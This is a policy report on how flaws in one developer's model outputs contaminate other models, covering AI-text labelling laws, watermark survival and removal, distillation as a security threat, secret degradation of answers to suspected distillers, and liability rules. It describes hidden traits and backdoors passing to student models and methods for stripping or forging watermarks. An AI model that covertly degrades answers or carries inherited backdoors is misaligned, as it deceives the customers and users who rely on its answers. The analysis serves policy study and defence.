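Labels and watermarks currently keep very little model-written text out of training data. The EU now makes AI companies mark much of the text their systems produce, but it exempts several kinds of output that can carry unwanted traits, and rewriting or translating the text can remove the marks. The EU, California and China adopted their labelling laws mainly to protect people from deception, and none of these laws requires developers to check for marks before training a model.

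### What the EU's rules require

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires a provider, meaning a company that offers an AI system under its own name, to put a machine-readable mark on the system's text, images, audio and video, and to give people a way to detect that mark. A deployer, meaning a business or public body that uses the system, must visibly label deepfakes and some published text.

The duty to label covers little of the text that a crawler collects. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), it applies only to text that informs the public about matters of public interest, and publishers are exempt if someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. People who use AI for purely personal purposes do not have to label its output. If one of them pastes a chatbot's answer about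 two medicines into a forum, the only mark that could alert developer B is a watermark from the chatbot's provider.

The rules took effect on August 2, 2026, but providers had until December 2 to start marking the outputs of systems already on the market. PPC Land's *Claude text gains invisible watermarks across 5 Anthropic products* (2026) noted that text from a Claude model released early in the year might therefore be unmarked until December. Providers never have to mark text that their systems generated before August 2, so several years of chatbot answers will stay unmarked on the web.

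To show that they comply, providers can follow Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), published on June 10. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of national representatives, judged it adequate for this purpose in July, according to Reed Smith (2026). The Code generally asks for two layers of marking, such as signed metadata and a watermark, but a watermark is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the watermark is required only for text longer than 200 tokens, about 150 English words. Lomba and Roldão (2026), in *The transparency of AI-generated content*, give the threshold as 200 characters, but the unit is more likely tokens because text watermarks work token by token.

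By November 18, 103 organisations had signed the part of the Code for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but also Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council, so the total is a poor guide to how much of the world's AI-generated text will carry marks. Alibaba, Amazon, DeepSeek and xAI had not signed. Article 50 still binds them if they offer AI systems in the EU, but they have to demonstrate compliance another way.

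A legal duty to mark text matters because a company that does so when its competitors don't can lose customers. According to Search Engine Journal (2026), OpenAI dropped an earlier watermarking plan after almost 30% of ChatGPT users in a company survey said watermarking would make them use it less.

### Text that needs no mark

The Commission exempts from marking outputs that are unlikely to deceive anyone, including short sequences of numbers, source code, and messages that pass only between machines. These exemptions make sense for the law's purpose, but in the owl experiment a teacher model's preference passed to its student through such numbers and code. An AI agent's intermediate reasoning needs no mark either, although it is often what a developer most wants to copy. If A's bad advice about the two medicines is a single sentence, it is also too short to need a watermark.

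Releasing an AI system under an open licence doesn't exempt it from Article 50. If A releases a complete chatbot this way, A must still ensure that the chatbot marks its outputs. If A releases only the model's weights, Article 50 doesn't apply, though the Commission encourages A to build in some form of marking. According to Slaughter and May (2026), the first draft of the Code would have placed firm obligations on model providers that signed it. The final version made these measures voluntary. The human rights group WITNESS (2026), which works with video evidence, had asked for stronger requirements for open-weight models.

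Stronger requirements would be hard to enforce. A watermark like Claude's comes from the software that chooses each word, so anyone who runs open weights with their own software can leave it out. If B generates its own training data this way, it knows the source, but a developer who later finds that text on a website won't know a model wrote it.

### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, but not in text such as a chatbot's answers. The state passed it in 2024 and later moved its starting date from January 1 to August 2, 2026. It applies to providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. The disclosure identifies the provider, the system's version and the time of creation, which is the information a developer would need to find and remove a bad batch of training data.

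China's labelling measures, in force since September 1, 2025, require visible labels on some AI-generated text and hidden labels in file metadata. The hidden label includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Online platforms must check uploaded files for these labels and tell readers whether the content is, may be, or is suspected of being AI-generated.

The Chinese platform notices could help a developer filter its training data, because a crawler can easily recognise a standard notice. But a user can ask a provider for text without the visible label if they accept responsibility for labelling it. The hidden label also disappears when someone copies the text out of its file.

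China requires platforms to read marks but doesn't require developers to check for them before training, and the EU's rules have the same gap. The European Commission describes Article 50 as a response to "risks of deception and manipulation", and its guidelines list regulators, researchers, journalists, platforms and rights-holders among those who benefit from marking, without mentioning AI developers. Signatories to the Code do promise to keep existing metadata marks, including other companies', on content that their system takes as input and transforms into an output, according to the text quoted by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry. This covers a photograph that a customer uploads for editing, but not a web page that a developer collects for training or a watermark in plain text.

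### How much of the web is model-written?

Estimates of how much web text is model-written vary widely, partly because researchers count different things. Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, ran its own detector on 900,000 English-language pages that were new in April 2025. It found some AI-generated content on 74% of them but classed only 2.5% as purely AI-generated. A developer discarding "model-written" pages from this sample could therefore remove 2.5% or 74% of them, depending on whether it counted pages that mix AI and human writing.

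Graphite, a marketing firm, sampled 65,000 English-language articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pretraining. It counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. By this measure, AI-generated articles overtook human-written ones in November 2024, and the two stayed roughly equal in number until the data ended in May 2025. The detector wrongly flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, which is too few to explain the result. The sample may still overstate AI's share of the web, because many news publishers block Common Crawl.

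*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,000 articles from newspapers' websites and estimated that about 9% were at least partly AI-generated. Of 100 flagged articles checked by hand, only five disclosed the use of AI. A crawler that relied on visible labels to exclude AI-generated text would have collected the other 95.

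These studies measured new pages, but a web crawl also contains old ones. If a crawl held equal amounts of text from each of the last ten years, and models wrote half the text from the last three, models would have written 15% of the crawl. The studies are also more than a year old, and models have probably written more of the web since then. Detectors built for 2025's models may miss some of the newer text.

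### Do marks survive editing and republication?

A text watermark survives copying because the pattern is in the words. Metadata is easier to lose, since copying an answer out of a document leaves it behind, and websites often strip it when they convert files.

Rewriting weakens a watermark gradually. Kirchenbauer and colleagues asked people to thoroughly paraphrase watermarked text for *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). The test then needed about 800 tokens on average to find the watermark, with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. A long article would still be easy to identify after light editing, but a completely rewritten 500-token answer often wouldn't be.

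Translation damages watermarks more because it replaces nearly every word. In *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, Zhiwei He and colleagues (2024) found that detection was close to random guessing after a model's answer was translated into another language. The EU's rules make this worse, because the Commission treats AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark. A website can put a watermarked English answer through an AI translator and lawfully publish an unmarked Spanish version. But a tool that summarises or substantially rewrites the answer must add its own mark.

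A developer that wants to hide its sources can remove watermarks more effectively than ordinary editing does. *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models* (Jovanović, Staab and Vechev, 2024) showed that an attacker could, for less than $50, learn enough about several published watermarks to remove or forge them with an average success rate above 80%. Forgery threatens filtering too, because someone could add a fake watermark to a rival's human-written articles so that crawlers would discard them.

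No published study appears to have measured what share of marked texts still carry their marks after circulating on the web. Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no widely accepted benchmarks for marking, so providers will at first test their marks by their own methods. A provider could report excellent results on fresh text from its own model, which would be little evidence that the mark would still be detectable in a forum post two years later.

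### Who can read the marks?

B can use a surviving watermark only if B can detect it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a free public tool for checking files, but detection of text watermarks is in a private preview for eligible organisations. The Code allows this restriction because, as Lomba and Roldão explain, it reserves less reliable forms of detection, including watermark detection in plain text, for specialists. Freshfields' list of groups that must always have free access without volume limits includes regulators, journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers, but not companies that want to clean their training data.

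Providers have good reason to be cautious about sharing watermark detectors, since a distiller could use one to check whether it had removed a watermark. But a provider could give trusted developers access under a contract, much as companies share information about security flaws before publishing it.

B would also have to check each document for many providers' marks. Signatories must make their watermark detectors work together by February 2, 2027. For example, they could run a shared detector or add a public signal that shows which company's detector to use. In its guidelines, the Commission favours detection that can run on a person's own device, which would let B scan billions of pages without sending them to its competitors.

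### Filtering a million documents

Suppose B collects a million documents, and models wrote 300,000 of them. Providers marked 40% of those, or 120,000, and the marks survived in half, or 60,000. B's detector removes 95% of the documents with surviving marks, or 57,000. It also wrongly removes 1% of the 700,000 human-written documents, or 7,000. That leaves 243,000 model-written documents out of 936,000, so the model-written share falls only from 30% to about 26%.

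These numbers are invented, but changing them one at a time shows which improvements would matter.

| Change to the example | Model-written share after filtering |
|---|---|
| No change | 26.0% |
| The detector makes no mistakes | 25.5% |
| Every mark survives | 21.2% |
| Providers mark all model-written text | 18.5% |
| Providers mark everything and every mark survives | 2.1% |

A better detector would barely help, because 240,000 of the 300,000 model-written documents have no mark left to detect. Wider marking would help more, but even if every provider complied, B would still miss the half that had lost their marks. The good result in the last row is possible only if providers mark all their text, including old text and text from open models, and nobody translates or rewrites it.

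The 1% error rate is too high an estimate for a single watermark. At the paraphrasing study's false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, a test would wrongly flag about 7 of the 700,000 human-written documents. But if B had to run separate tests for 100 providers, they would wrongly flag about 700 in total.

B could instead use a classifier, which recognises the general style of model-written text and needs no marks. If a classifier found 80% of the model-written documents and wrongly removed 4% of the human-written ones, the model-written share would fall to about 8%, far better than with the original filter. But B would lose 28,000 human-written documents. The errors might also affect some groups of writers more than others. Early detectors, for example, often mistook essays by non-native English speakers for AI-generated text.

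### Why a mark can't separate good text from bad

Watermarks don't distinguish dangerous answers from correct ones. Suppose 1% of the 300,000 model-written documents, or 3,000, contain dangerous advice, and providers marked them as often as the rest. B's filter would remove 570 of them, along with 56,430 harmless documents, and leave 2,430 dangerous ones in the training data. More would remain if the dangerous documents came mostly from developers that ignored the marking rules. The filter would also keep any human-written page with the same advice.

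Some of the discarded text could have made B's model safer. In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI improved alignment, and models had written all of them. If those documents had been watermarked, a developer that filtered out all watermarked text would have lost the benefit. Filtering makes even less sense for a fine-tuning set that B deliberately built from another model's answers, because it would remove the whole set.

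Marks would be more useful to B if it kept the marked text and recorded its source. If A later announced a flaw in its model's answers, B could search for A's watermark and recheck only those documents. The Code encourages providers to record the model version and the time of generation in metadata, but plain text can't carry that metadata. If the watermark identified only A, B would have to use its own crawl records to estimate when the text was generated.

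Watermarks could also help B check data before buying it. A reseller has little reason to rewrite thousands of answers, so any watermarks should still be strong. If the seller claimed that one company's model wrote the answers but tests detected another company's watermark, B could refuse the data.

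## What changes when governments treat distillation as a security threat?

In 2026 the US government began to treat large-scale distillation by Chinese companies as a security threat, and it now advises American developers to secretly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. The policy may slow the spread of powerful models that lack safeguards, but it also gives upstream developers an official reason to make their outputs worse on purpose. It does little about contamination that happens between American companies, under open licences or through the web.

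### From company complaints to an official warning

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of drawing more than 16 million exchanges from Claude. It attributed about 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. That month, OpenAI also accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to The Next Web. These were still complaints about competitors, and Lichtenberg (2026) placed them in a long-running debate over the line between fraud and standard industry practice.

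The White House took up the complaint on April 23, when Michael Kratsios, who directs its Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memorandum known as NSTM-4. He accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. He promised that the government would share intelligence with American AI companies and explore ways to hold the foreign companies accountable. He also conceded that the copies don't match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

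In July, the White House accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). But Kratsios also defended "legitimate" distillation, which he said "plays a vital role" in open innovation (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026). So the government objects to covert, large-scale copying but accepts distillation itself.

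The most detailed accusations came on September 8, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. Three weeks later, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described a campaign, first seen in early July, to extract the model reasoning that OpenAI normally hides from customers.

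Officials and companies often call distillation theft. LawAI argues that policymakers should recognise how it differs from stealing a model, and should focus on illegitimate access. The difference also matters for alignment, because someone who steals the weights of A's model gets the refusals A trained into it, while a distiller gets another model that may have learned the skills without the refusals.

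### How much did distillation contribute?

DeepSeek has denied that R1 learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. The agencies say that distillation is the core of the six companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement".

There is little public evidence for that stronger claim. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the list includes Claude 3.7 and GPT-5, which came out after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. DeepSeek later updated R1 and V3, so some of the later models could have contributed to the updates, but not to the original R1, which made the company famous. GPT-5 also came out in August 2025, which is late for a campaign that supposedly ended in mid-2025.

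The agencies' list for Moonshot raises a different problem because it includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released under a permissive licence. Anyone may train on that model's outputs, and NVIDIA reports doing so.

The volume of data is inconclusive too. If DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 150 million tokens, about 0.001% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained V3. That is far too little to replace pretraining, but 150,000 good answers would make a large fine-tuning set. DeepSeek may also have used other companies' models much more than it used Claude.

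SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) points out that the agencies infer that Beijing knew about the campaigns and give no direct evidence that it directed them. It is reasonable to believe that the six companies trained on American models' outputs, in some cases deceptively. It is unknown how much worse their models would be without those outputs.

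### The bills in Congress

According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283) would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the entities responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. Its sponsors introduced it on April 15, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) still urged Congress to pass it. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* calls for further measures to address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

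Lawmakers from both parties proposed a milder bill in October. It would have NIST, the federal standards agency, develop guidance on countering distillation, and would bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Such guidance could help a small developer that has no security team, but it would focus on protecting outputs from rivals and wouldn't cover how a downstream developer can check those outputs for flaws.

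The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 could affect downstream developers more directly, if its Section 1651 survives negotiations with the House. The section deals with derivative models, defined as models whose weights or training data come substantially from another model. B's assistant could meet that definition if it was trained on a Chinese model's answers, even if B is American, started from its own base model and copied no Chinese weights. A licence allowing B to train on those answers wouldn't change where the data came from.

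Much would depend on the word "substantially". B's 50,000 answers could be its model's entire fine-tuning set but a tiny fraction of all the text the model trained on. The model would not be a derivative if the test were total volume, but it might well be one if the test were influence on how the assistant behaves. B would need records detailed enough to apply either test, and a buyer who wanted to avoid derivative models would have to ask B for them.

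A derivative-model rule could also catch companies that have been unusually honest. NVIDIA has disclosed that it trained Nemotron partly on text from Alibaba's models, and the US agencies say Alibaba improved its Qwen models by distilling Claude and GPT-5. Text from American models can therefore influence a Chinese model, whose output is then used to train another American model. A rule based on origin would draw attention to that path, but it would treat a carefully tested derivative the same as a dangerous one.

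### Altering answers in secret

The agencies recommend that American developers "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers to make the copied text less useful. SecureWorld lists three kinds of change: shallower reasoning, a different but still correct line of reasoning, and variations in style. The developer wouldn't tell the account holder, because a distiller who knew about the change could work around it, but the agencies want developers to tell safety researchers and outside evaluators about any changes.

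None of the three changes requires A to write anything false, which matters a great deal for liability. But shallower reasoning will produce more mistakes on hard questions, even if A doesn't intend them.

| Change to the answers | Risk to a customer flagged by mistake | Risk to users of a student model |
|---|---|---|
| Different style | Low | Low |
| Another correct line of reasoning | Low | Low |
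| Shallower reasoning | Moderate, since hard questions get more wrong answers | Moderate, if the student learns to skip checks |
| Deliberate errors (not among the agencies' examples) | High | High |

The exception for researchers is sensible, because an evaluator who unknowingly tested altered answers would report on a model that ordinary customers don't use. But the exception protects only the researchers A knows about. An academic who sends thousands of similar questions from an ordinary account looks a lot like a distiller, and someone studying subliminal learning may technically be one.

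Even a good detector can flag more innocent customers than distillers if distillers are rare. Suppose A has a million accounts, 1,000 of which belong to distillers. If its detector catches 95% of distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, A would alter the answers of 950 distillers and 4,995 innocent customers. If A required stronger evidence, and so caught only 70% of distillers but wrongly flagged one innocent account in 10,000, it would alter the answers of 700 distillers and about 100 innocent customers. The choice of threshold matters more than overall accuracy. *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* (Hsiao, 2026) describes the advice as applying to "high-confidence" malicious requests, but the agencies' summary refers to "suspected" attempts, a much lower standard of evidence.

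### When the suspect is an innocent customer

Suppose a company that makes hospital software tests a new product by sending 40,000 questions about drug interactions to A's model in one weekend. A's detector wrongly flags this as distillation, and A shortens the model's reasoning. One of the shorter answers misses a dangerous combination, a nurse relies on it, and a patient is injured.

A would be in a worse position than if its model had made a mistake, because it chose to lower the quality of the answers and hid the change. The software company therefore had no reason to check the answers more closely or switch providers. A's terms probably disclaim accuracy, but warning customers that a model can be wrong is different from secretly giving them less than they paid for. OpenAI's 2025 business agreement, for example, lifts its cap on liability for wilful wrongdoing. The software company would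 argue that a deliberate downgrade qualified, and the patient never agreed to the cap.

Federal law also forbids deceptive business practices, which can include leaving out facts that would matter to a reasonable customer. A would have a stronger defence if its terms stated prominently that it may alter answers when it suspects distillation. Such a notice wouldn't tip off any particular suspect, since the agencies have already made the practice public. SecureWorld notes that legitimate heavy users may now wonder whether they are getting worse answers.

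The government's advice gives A no immunity. It may help A show that altering a real distiller's answers was reasonable, but it does much less to justify altering an innocent customer's answers by mistake. A could reduce the danger by exempting medical and other high-risk questions from alteration, or by suspending the account instead when the stakes are high. Suspension can be expensive for an innocent customer, but the customer knows about it and can appeal.

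### Traps and the defence of property

The law on traps offers a comparison, though no court appears to have applied it to a model's outputs. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the owners of an empty Iowa farmhouse rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door. It badly injured a man who had come to steal old bottles. The Iowa Supreme Court upheld his $30,000 award because owners may not use force likely to kill or seriously injure someone merely to protect property, even against a thief.

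In one respect, an older English case, *Bird v. Holbrook* (1828), is closer to the agencies' advice, because the defendant deliberately gave no warning. He had set a spring gun in his walled tulip garden, and a notice would have made it harder to catch the thief he was after. The gun wounded a young man who had climbed in to retrieve a neighbour's peahen. The court held the defendant liable and gave great weight to the lack of notice.

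Owners can still protect their property with traps that don't threaten serious injury. The telephone company in *Feist v. Rural* (1991) had planted fictitious listings in its directory to detect copying, and four of them turned up in a rival's directory. Because a false statement that two medicines are safe together can put someone in hospital, rather than just waste a caller's time, A could hardly defend it as the same kind of precaution.

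By this comparison, altering style or reasoning is more like putting up a fence than setting a spring gun. Inserting deliberate medical errors would be much closer to setting the gun, even though A would be using words instead of force and might never see the person hurt. A misidentified customer would also have a stronger claim under this comparison, because American law generally makes an owner who uses force against a supposed trespasser bear the risk of a mistake, unless the other person caused the mistake. A customer that registered under a false name would therefore have a weaker claim.

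B's user is in a different position from the thief and the misidentified customer. Suppose B obtained A's answers through false accounts, A altered those answers, and B trained and released a student model that gave the user bad advice. A might have a defence against B, which deceived it, but that defence would not apply to the user, who took nothing from A. Courts would ask whether A created an unreasonable risk to bystanders, and whether it could have protected itself more safely by blocking the account.

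A would reply that a blocked distiller may come back, while altered answers make copying less worthwhile. That is a real advantage, but A loses another argument that it could try in an ordinary contamination case. It can't say that it didn't expect anyone to train on its answers, because altering them serves its purpose only if someone does.

The user would still usually have an easier case against B. If A had only shortened the reasoning in its outputs, the user would have a weak claim against A, because a less thorough answer isn't necessarily dangerous. If A had planted errors on medical subjects, the user could argue strongly that A knowingly endangered people, and a court might award punitive damages. B might also sue A over the damage to its model, but B's own deception could defeat that claim.

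### What competitors can tell each other

The agencies also want developers to share information, because one company may see only part of a campaign. But the developers are competitors, and antitrust law restricts what they can agree on. SecureWorld notes that the agencies don't specify who would organise the sharing or what legal protection the companies would need.

US courts judge exchanges of information between competitors by their purpose and effects, rather than treating them as automatically illegal, because the Supreme Court recognised in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that such exchanges can make markets more efficient. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk is low if one developer tells another which technical signs exposed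 a fraudulent account, but much higher if they discuss prices, product plans or which customers deserve access.

A joint decision to cut off B would be the most legally risky kind of cooperation. In *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941), dress designers had agreed not to supply shops that also sold copies of their designs. The Supreme Court held the boycott unlawful and said it would have been so even if the copying itself was wrongful. AI developers that jointly refused to serve suspected distillers would be acting similarly. They are safer if each reviews the shared evidence and decides for itself.

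The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 created an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about cyber threats. But the Act doesn't count conduct as a threat if it only breaks a consumer service's terms. The exemption probably wouldn't cover sharing information about a developer that opened a consumer account honestly and trained on the answers, though it would more likely cover information about large-scale fraud. The Act's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress has since extended it only for short periods.

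*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had tried to secure a new antitrust exemption for AI. A narrow exemption could be useful for alignment if it covered both warnings about model flaws and efforts to detect distillers. Developer A, for example, should be able to tell its rivals that its model gave bad medical advice between March and June. A broad exemption could let the largest companies agree on who may train on their outputs, which would extend their anti-training clauses to people who never signed them.

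### Does the security approach protect alignment?

The alignment case for restricting distillation is that capabilities can spread faster than safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, warns in *Adversarial Distillation* that malicious actors can copy a model's core capabilities without necessarily copying its safety measures. The distillation experiments give this some support, since students often become less safe than their teachers. This is more concerning if the students then help build other models. CNAS (2026) notes that MiniMax already describes its M2.7 model as having assisted in its own training.

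The defences may also be working. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data that distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Such a cut could severely hamper a distiller that needs millions of varied examples to copy a broad set of skills.

Treating distillation as a security threat is less effective against contamination than against the spread of capabilities. At the scale of Anthropic's February allegation, a 99% cut in exchanges would still leave 160,000, more than three times B's 50,000 answers. A few thousand answers with the same mistake about two medicines could be enough to teach a student model that mistake. If A also alters the remaining answers, fewer capabilities may spread, but anyone who does train on those answers will be using worse data.

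The security approach also leaves out most of the ways outputs pass between developers. Musk's admission about xAI concerned one American company training on another's models, but the agencies list only Chinese companies as offenders. An open licence makes access legitimate but does not remove the risk of hidden traits. A developer that scrapes a forum has no account for A to detect. If a misidentified customer posts A's altered answers there, A's defence against one developer could contaminate the training data of several others.

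## Which rules would best protect alignment across developers?

The best way to protect alignment would probably be to require both that downstream developers test their models before release and that upstream developers warn others about serious flaws in their own models. Existing rules do only part of this. Contract, copyright and security rules mostly control who may copy a model's outputs, while disclosure and labelling rules show where text came from. Liability addresses dangerous models directly, but only after an injury, and it seldom reaches the upstream developer.

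### Five tests for a rule

A rule against output contamination should cover all four routes: direct queries, bought transcripts, scraped pages and open models. It should place the duty on someone who can prevent the harm, and rely on evidence that a court or regulator can get. It should apply to foreign developers and developers of open models, while still allowing safety research and synthetic data that improves models.

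*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the research group LawAI, gives two reasons why evidence matters. The certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity, so better detection may achieve more than higher fines. A rule that nobody can enforce may also be worse than no rule, because it creates an illusion of oversight.

| Rule | All four routes? | Duty on someone able to act? | Obtainable evidence? | Foreign and open-model developers? | Room for research and helpful synthetic data? |
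|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | No, mainly direct queries | Partly: B must not train, but needn't test | Good for false accounts, weaker for training | Weak: foreign firms are hard to sue, and open licences often allow training | Little, unless the provider gives permission |
| Copyright (US) | No: outputs usually have no copyright | No: the claim belongs to whoever owns the wording | Weak | Varies by country | Plenty now, less if outputs gained protection |
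| Liability | Yes against B, rarely against A | Yes: B can test its model | Good for the defect, poor for its source | Only within a court's reach; EU law exempts some free releases | Mostly, since unreleased research models rarely injure anyone |
| Disclosure (EU) | Direct queries and open models | Partly: B can name A's model but not A's undisclosed flaws | Mostly B's own records | Yes, if they offer the model in the EU | Yes |
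| Labelling (EU) | Partly: most useful for bought and scraped text | Partly: A must mark, but B needn't check | Fades with rewriting, and A holds the key | Foreign services yes, bare weights no | Yes, unless B discards all marked text |
| Security (US) | Direct queries and some resellers | Partly: A can block accounts but can't fix B's model | Good, from A's logs | Aimed at foreign firms, but not at open models | Little: researchers can look like distillers |

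Liability covers the most routes because the patient's case against B doesn't depend on where the flaw came from. That advantage disappears if B is bankrupt or abroad. Security rules don't make up for this, because they can stop B from collecting more answers but do nothing about a model B has already trained.

Contract and security rules depend on A's access logs, so they work best against false accounts and are much less effective once the text leaves A's servers. No rule in the table reliably gets B the information it most needs, which is that A's medicine answers were wrong between March and June.

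### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

One theory places liability on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent a harm most cheaply. The Federalist Society's *Best Cost Avoider* traces the idea to Guido Calabresi's 1970 book *The Costs of Accidents*. Coleman's *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents* calls Calabresi's book the most important work on the theory of accident law in fifty years. If the law makes the least-cost avoider pay for accidents, that party has a reason to prevent them whenever prevention costs less than the harm, and nobody else wastes money on the same precaution.

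The least-cost avoider is often hard to identify. *Mapping AI Policy* gives the example of someone relying on false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the company offering the service could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the text, and the user could have checked it. The paper suggests that developers and the companies offering the service may be best placed to prevent unpredictable errors. B is both the developer and the service provider for its own users, so it seems to be the least-cost avoider. But A could correct its medical answers once for everyone who trains on them.

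Suppose, using invented numbers, that N downstream developers train on A's answers. Each faces a 20% risk of losing 100, so its expected loss is 20. A can take a precaution that costs 8 in total and halves every downstream developer's risk. Each downstream developer can take a precaution that costs 3 and cuts its own risk by three quarters. If they all take their precautions, each downstream developer's expected loss falls to an eighth of 20, or 2.5.

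| Who takes care | Total cost | N = 1 | N = 3 | N = 4 | N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20N | 20 | 60 | 80 | 200 |
| A only | 8 + 10N | 18 | 38 | 48 | 108 |
| Downstream developers only | 8N | 8 | 24 | 32 | 80 |
| Both | 8 + 5.5N | 13.5 | 24.5 | 30 | 63 |

With one downstream developer, it is cheapest for only that developer to take care, but with ten, it is cheapest for A and the downstream developers all to do so. Once the downstream developers are taking care, A's precaution saves another 2.5 for each of them, which justifies its cost of 8 if there are at least four. A rule that picked a single least-cost avoider would miss the best result when both sides should take care.

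The example assumes that A's precaution and B's catch different flaws. If B's tests would find every flaw that A's precaution would catch, A's precaution adds nothing and downstream care alone is always cheapest. If A knows about a flaw that B's tests would miss, such as a backdoor with an unusual trigger, the case for an upstream duty is stronger than in the example.

Getting both sides to act is a separate problem. If ten downstream developers bear all the losses, A has no financial reason to pay 8 for its precaution. The precaution would save the downstream developers 25 in total, but only 2.5 each, so none of them would pay the 8 either. Splitting the losses would solve this if A bore between 32% and 60% of each one. Below 32%, A would save less than its precaution costs, and above 60%, each downstream developer would save less than its own precaution costs. With four or five downstream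 developers, no such split gets both sides to act, even though total costs would still be lowest if both did.

Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa (2007), in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, found a similar problem when either of two parties could prevent an accident. Each party's care lowers the other's expected liability as well as its own. If neither knows which of them a court would blame, both take too little care. Fines work better, because a regulator can fine a careless party even if no accident happens. Their model covers accidents that only one party should prevent, but A and B are similarly tempted to rely on each other. They also assume an ideal regulator, though they acknowledge that private interests can capture a real one.

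### A duty to test before release

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers requiring downstream developers, the companies that modify someone else's model, to test it for new dangerous capabilities and to report incidents. It recommends that governments start with voluntary guidance and some duties on upstream developers, then add targeted duties on downstream developers if they could still raise risks to an unacceptable level.

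The proposal concerns modified models, such as a fine-tuned copy of Qwen. Extending it to models trained on another company's outputs is a reasonable inference from the contamination evidence, because B has the same need to test for inherited flaws whether it started from A's weights or trained on A's text.

The main practical objection, which Williams and colleagues raise themselves, is that downstream developers are numerous, varied and spread across the world. A regulator couldn't watch them all, and a fixed testing cost would hurt a small company more than a large one. Lawmakers could limit the duty to models with many users or to high-risk uses. Testing a model on a few hundred questions about common drug combinations would cost very little compared with training it.

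B may also not know what to test for. Thousands of ordinary tests could miss a backdoor like the one that made student models answer in French. A testing duty therefore works much better if A has to tell B about flaws it already knows about.

A duty on B alone could also make A less careful. An article in Fast Company Middle East compares this to a food-safety rule that covers only restaurants. Suppliers might check less because they expect restaurants to inspect the food, and meals might be no safer. The comparison fits output contamination well, because A has even less reason to be careful than a food supplier does when it never agreed to serve the developers using its outputs.

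### A duty to warn about known flaws

Williams and colleagues expect that some regulation of upstream developers will be necessary, such as required safeguards or limits on how others can modify their models. These measures help little when B copies only the model's answers. A duty to warn would suit that situation better. This idea is an inference from product law, under which many American states already require manufacturers to warn about some dangers they discover after a sale.

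Developer A often doesn't know who trained on its model's answers, so it would have to publish any warning about a flaw. The warning could list the affected versions and dates and include a few test questions, so that developer B could check its own model even if B couldn't tell which of its data came from A. *Mapping AI Policy* observes that rules applied upstream tend to be blunt, because upstream companies know less about how people will use a model. A warning is less blunt than a ban, since B can decide whether the flaw matters for its product.

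But a duty that covers only known flaws gives A a reason not to look for them. Lawmakers could require a minimum amount of testing, or extend the duty to flaws that a reasonable developer would have found. A public warning could also help attackers by revealing which questions make the model misbehave. Software companies deal with this by fixing a security flaw before they disclose it, but A can't fix the models that other developers have already trained, so some of those developers' users would be exposed for longer.

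The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns to reduce risks from advanced technology, proposes stronger rules in a model bill for American states. The bill would treat the most advanced AI models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability across a model's value chain, so an injured person could collect full compensation from any one of the liable parties.

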